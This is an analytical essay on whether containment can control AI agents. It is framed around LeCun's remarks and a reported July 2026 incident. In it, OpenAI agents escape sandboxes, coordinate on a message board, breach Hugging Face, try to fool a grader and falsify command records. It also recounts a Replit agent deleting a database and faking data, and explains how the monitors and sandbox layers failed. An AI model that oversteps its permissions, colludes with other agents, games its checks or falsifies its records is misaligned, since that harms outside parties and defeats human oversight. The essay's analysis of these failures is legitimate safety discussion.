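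But the sandboxes shared an internal service from which agents could install software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents began using this service in May to leave each other notes and reach the internet. On 4 July their traffic brought the service down. The security team closed one known hole, removed exposed passwords and rebuilt the service, which also wiped the notes. On 8 July, the day OpenAI says the rebuild was finished, agents found another way onto the internet and started a new message board.

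Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what happened next. Their paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reports that about 1,200 agents used the new board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which escalated on 11 July. The agents ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers and obtained passwords and some private data before the company cut them off on 13 July.

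Other agents then kept breaking into OpenAI's research systems until 19 July, when a security alert led someone to investigate. On 20 July, OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack, which Hugging Face had publicly disclosed four days earlier.

In 2023 LeCun dismissed the fear that people would accidentally build a superintelligent AI that escapes before anyone realises, calling it "just preposterous" and "not the way anything works in the world" (Fortune, 2023). The July 2026 agents were not superintelligent, so they did not prove him wrong. But their owner took nine days to find out that they had attacked another company, which is a reason to doubt that people would notice an escape in time.

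Anthropic also disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three outside organisations during evaluations its staff had set up wrongly, Anadolu Agency reported. Meta and Google disclosed breaches too. On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, according to the Press Trust of India.

### "Exactly what they've been asked to do"

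In his October interview with Forlini, LeCun said he had "zero concerns" about the rogue agents and called the incidents "totally preventable". "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said. He added that the sandboxes "were leaky and horribly designed" and that many AI laboratories don't understand computer security. An OpenAI safety researcher had made much the same complaint about security that week. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, had also held OpenAI's management responsible.

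The remark about the agents is partly right. OpenAI had asked them to break into software as a test, and they were trying to pass it. Fortune (2026) quoted Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Cheating on a test is also very different from wanting to dominate people, the motive LeCun has always said machines would lack.

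Taken literally, though, the remark is false. The instructions told each agent to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other method would fail, and Hugging Face was not a target. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task but joined it anyway. OpenAI quotes one agent as writing in its reasoning, "This is arguably unauthorized," and a few words later, "Yet goal solution."

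The agents attacked Hugging Face because they were mistaken about how OpenAI would grade them. Within hours of starting the message board, they had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. But they had read the benchmark's published paper and concluded that a grader would check how they got each flag, so they spent days looking for a way to fool it. According to Greenblatt's summary, the most common reason they gave for joining the attack was to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI had never installed that check, so an agent that submitted the calculated flag would have passed.

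Many of the agents also had impossible tasks. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30 to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved. The agents rarely gave up, and they took greater risks the longer they worked.

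The agents also influenced each other. One agent stopped because it had no permission to attack outside systems. Another then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation and carried on. Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, and over 90% joined in. Some agents refused, and one of them wrote "Clearly unethical. We won't" in its reasoning.

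LeCun could argue in his defence that the agents were obeying orders, though from other agents. OpenAI had trained them to work with other agents on some tasks, so they may have treated messages on the board as instructions. Wijk and colleagues mention this possibility but did not investigate it.

The evidence about the agents' reasoning also has a weakness. There were more than a thousand very long transcripts, too many for the investigators to read themselves, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack, do most of the reading. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. Wijk and colleagues worry that this made their account too charitable to the agents. If it did, LeCun's remark is even less accurate.

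The agents appear to have done what training had rewarded. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the main model involved and found that agents had searched more and more often for hidden files and for weaknesses in their environment. Some of this cheating had earned rewards, so training had reinforced it.

LeCun's remark is also odd coming from him. If 700 agents were doing exactly what OpenAI had asked, language models are controllable and OpenAI gave them bad instructions. If they broke their instructions, the incident is some of the best evidence yet for what he said at Harvard. He could have said that the agents were uncontrollable, as he had warned, and therefore needed better sandboxes.

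### How bad were the sandboxes?

OpenAI says that it had tested and validated the sandbox, and that the agents escaped by combining previously unknown flaws in the software-installation service. Even without knowing about those flaws, an engineer could have objected to connecting thousands of supposedly isolated agents to one service that was itself connected to the internet, especially if the service wasn't built to keep its users apart. LeCun's "leaky" is therefore fair, and "horribly designed" is harsh but not absurd.

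The sandbox was only one of the things that failed. OpenAI had a monitoring system that reads agents' written reasoning and raises an alarm when something looks wrong, but did not run it on these evaluations. The company estimates the system's current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. OpenAI also says in its technical report that the safeguards it uses for customers would have detected the incident. One of its teams had seen agents using a message board in late May, but the people who handled the July outage didn't know what this meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several other warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

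This supports LeCun's view that the break-in was preventable. Each failure had an identifiable cause, and most had an obvious remedy. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever models as capable as Sol are trained or tested with tools. If staff get one of the most serious alerts and can't show within 30 minutes that it is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. It has also promised stricter isolation, and it delayed its largest planned training run while it made the changes.

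OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend) as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. LeCun's account leaves out the alignment failure, but this need not weaken his case, because the argument for containment already assumes that models will misbehave.

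The two halves affect each other. When OpenAI repeated the tests with the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT, the models' tendency to break into its infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. If one agent in 50 would otherwise try this, a hundredfold drop would leave one in 5,000, or four among 20,000 agents. A sandbox still has to contain the worst-behaved of them, because a few might be enough to involve many others. In July, a single agent started the main message board, and hundreds of others found it.

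### Two reports from Seoul

LeCun spoke about fine-tuning again in Seoul on 12 October, and two reports of what he said seem to contradict each other. 박 quotes him in Korean as saying that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers. The Chinese financial site JRJ paraphrases him as saying that certain prompts can get around the models' safety limits and that fine-tuning alone can hardly constrain their behaviour completely. The English quotations in The Korea Times don't resolve this, because they are about predicting the consequences of actions.

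The word "completely" matters in the Chinese account. Both reports are true if LeCun meant that fine-tuning prevents most dangerous answers but not all, which he has said since 2023. The Korean report covers the subject in half a sentence, and he is unlikely to have abandoned a position he had held for years without saying more about it. The Chinese version is therefore probably closer to his full view, but it is a translated paraphrase, and only his exact words could prove it.

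JRJ reports that LeCun also blamed poor containment for problems outside the laboratories. Asked about recent AI-related attacks on South Korean financial firms, he mostly blamed companies that deploy agents without enough security expertise, along with holes in the sandboxes. He also said that engineering could solve the difficulties of building the guardrails in his own design.

According to 박, LeCun said that developing AI with proper safety standards is safer than building jet aircraft. He added that AI advances gradually, so an AI with superhuman powers can't suddenly appear and rule humanity. Gradual progress gives people time, but they have to use it. OpenAI's agents had been misusing the installation service for two months before they attacked Hugging Face, and the company responded to the outage without seeing the larger problem.

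### Controlling outcomes, whatever is inside

In November 2026 Matt Garman, chief executive of Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, made a more careful case for containment. According to Hindustan Times, he wrote that companies earn trust by engineering systems so that "outcomes are controlled regardless of what's running inside them". He compared an AI "kill switch" to a car's emergency brake, which nobody relies on as the main way to stop. He also wants developers to test their controls under stress and monitor their models continuously, because the software sometimes acts unexpectedly.

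AWS sells infrastructure that companies would use to build such controls, so Garman has an interest in recommending them. But the principle is sensible. A bank limits how much money any cashier can hand over alone, because it can't be sure which cashiers are honest.

Better containment fits well with LeCun's first claim. If fine-tuning can't make a language model reliable, the natural remedy is to limit it from outside, which can be done before AMI Labs builds something better. A laboratory also has advantages over its own agents that a hospital doesn't have over an intruder. It decides what goes into the sandbox, can read the agents' reasoning, and can switch them all off.

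The incidents after July make the reply harder to defend. Anthropic's breaches came from evaluations that people had set up wrongly, so LeCun can attribute them to carelessness. OpenAI's incident of 20 September is harder for him to explain, because it came less than a month after the company had published its findings and described its improvements. The sandbox failed again, but the agent only consulted a chatbot, and OpenAI responded better by stopping the run. In July it had let its agents continue for more than a week.

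Laboratories also depend on outside software, and the flaws that let the agents out in July were in another company's product. According to Zvi's *AI #192*, testers hired to attack Anthropic's defences, or people acting as if they were, reached its internal messages that autumn through flaws in outside software. Zvi thought it lucky that most of the important intruders so far had been testers of this kind. LeCun may be right that the laboratories are bad at security, but if so, his confidence in containment depends on people he considers unqualified to provide it.

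### An agent that can't touch anything

The safest sandbox has no connection to anything outside it, but many agents need outside access to do their jobs. The Straits Times' *AI pioneer calls for digital trails and clearer accountability for AI agents* gives two examples of what can go wrong with such access. In 2026 a coding agent from Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude, deleted the entire working database of a software firm called PocketOS, along with its backups. In 2025 an agent from the coding platform Replit wiped a company's database after people told it to stop changing the code, then generated fake data to hide its mistakes.

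Neither agent had to escape from anything. The PocketOS agent had broad access to the firm's systems and used it to do something its users did not want. A perfect sandbox around the whole system would have kept the damage inside the company, but PocketOS would still have been harmed.

Garman's answer is to give an agent at most the permissions of the person operating it, and often far fewer. Matching the person's permissions may not be enough, because that person may well have the right to delete the database. Giving the agent fewer is more useful, since a coding agent can do most of its work on a copy of the data and never needs to be able to erase the backups. If it has to change the real database, a person can approve each change.

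Approval works well when an agent asks for it three times a day. If an agent makes 2,000 changes a day, somebody working an eight-hour shift would have to make a decision every 14 seconds, and would soon approve everything without looking. The company could require approval only for large changes, but then somebody has to write a rule for telling them from small ones. Guardrail objectives pose the same difficulty, though rules about databases are much easier to write than rules about human happiness.

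For many jobs, then, companies can contain agents well enough if they accept slower work. Companies will be tempted to remove the restrictions that slow agents the most, and those restrictions will look unnecessary after an agent has worked for a year without an accident.

### Better models and the same walls

Engineers usually protect a system with several layers, so that one failure doesn't cause a disaster. Suppose a laboratory runs 20,000 agents and puts three layers around each: the sandbox, a separate barrier between the sandbox and the internet, and a monitor that stops suspicious activity. If the layers fail independently, the chance that all three fail is the product of their failure rates.

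| Chance that each layer fails | Chance that all three fail | Expected escapes among 20,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001% | 0.02 |
| 5% | 0.0125% | 2.5 |
| 20% | 0.8% | 160 |

With three good layers, the laboratory could run the whole test 50 times and expect one escape. But if a more skilful model makes each layer 20 times as likely to fail, the expected number of escapes from the same sandbox rises 8,000-fold. The real layers also don't fail independently, because the skill that gets an agent through the first barrier helps with the second, and in July the agents shared what they had found with each other.

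Skill of this sort has grown quickly. The main model in the July attack was about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, which did far worse than GPT-6 Astra in AISI's hardened network simulation. A sandbox that was adequate for Sol may not stop Astra. The agents at OpenAI also worked on ways to falsify the records of what they did. In at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, the record showed a different command from the one that had run. Wijk and colleagues saw only small, obvious tests of this, aimed at fooling the automatic grader, but falsified records could also fool a monitor that relies on them.

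Defenders can use the same skill to find weaknesses first. OpenAI plans to have its models attack its isolation measures continuously, so that engineers can fix the weaknesses the models find. According to JRJ, LeCun again suggested in Seoul that AI may favour defenders in the long run, partly because they can share what they learn. This is plausible for a sandbox, since its owner can fix it before running anything dangerous inside.

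However, the attacker that matters most is the laboratory's newest model, and the only way to find out whether a sandbox will hold it is to put it in one and let it try to get out. A careful laboratory would begin with no outside connections and add them one at a time. That takes time, and OpenAI has already accepted "significant cost and delays" to its research for better containment. Engineering can't settle whether companies will keep accepting them while rivals release new models every few weeks, because that depends on competition.

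### Models that anyone can download

A developer who has made a model's weights public can use none of these measures. LeCun still defends publishing weights, for the sake of competition and the free spread of knowledge. On 22 November he accused Dario Amodei of "hyping the dangers so that open models would be made illegal" and of keeping control for himself. He compared this to the Ottoman Empire banning the printing press for Arabic. NDTV, which reproduces the post, notes that historians question some accounts of that ban and that printers in Aleppo, an Ottoman city, were producing Arabic books in 1706.

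Amodei had said in July that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and that those without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He worries about control, and told a US Senate hearing in 2023 that once a company releases a model without any control over it, it's "entirely out of your hands." LeCun's post is about Amodei's motives and doesn't address this worry.

NDTV also summarises the International AI Safety Report 2026, which Yoshua Bengio led and more than 30 countries and international organisations backed. The report acknowledges the benefits of open weights but raises the same concern about control, and adds that misuse is harder to prevent or trace when a model runs on a user's own computer.

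People who download a model can still contain their own copies, sometimes better than a customer of OpenAI could. A hospital could run an open model on machines with no internet connection, so that neither the model nor patients' records can get out. But if 10,000 people run copies of a dangerous model and 99.9% contain it properly, ten do not, and somebody who wants to use the model to attack a hospital has no reason to contain it.

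The containment reply therefore doesn't cover published weights, which leaves LeCun with the weakness reply and his trust in defenders. The weakness reply will be hard to maintain for long. The same international report puts the best open models less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent benchmarks, and OpenAI warned in August that open models would soon match those that attacked Hugging Face. After that attack, OpenAI locked away the weights of the model mainly responsible, which it could not have done if the weights had already been public.
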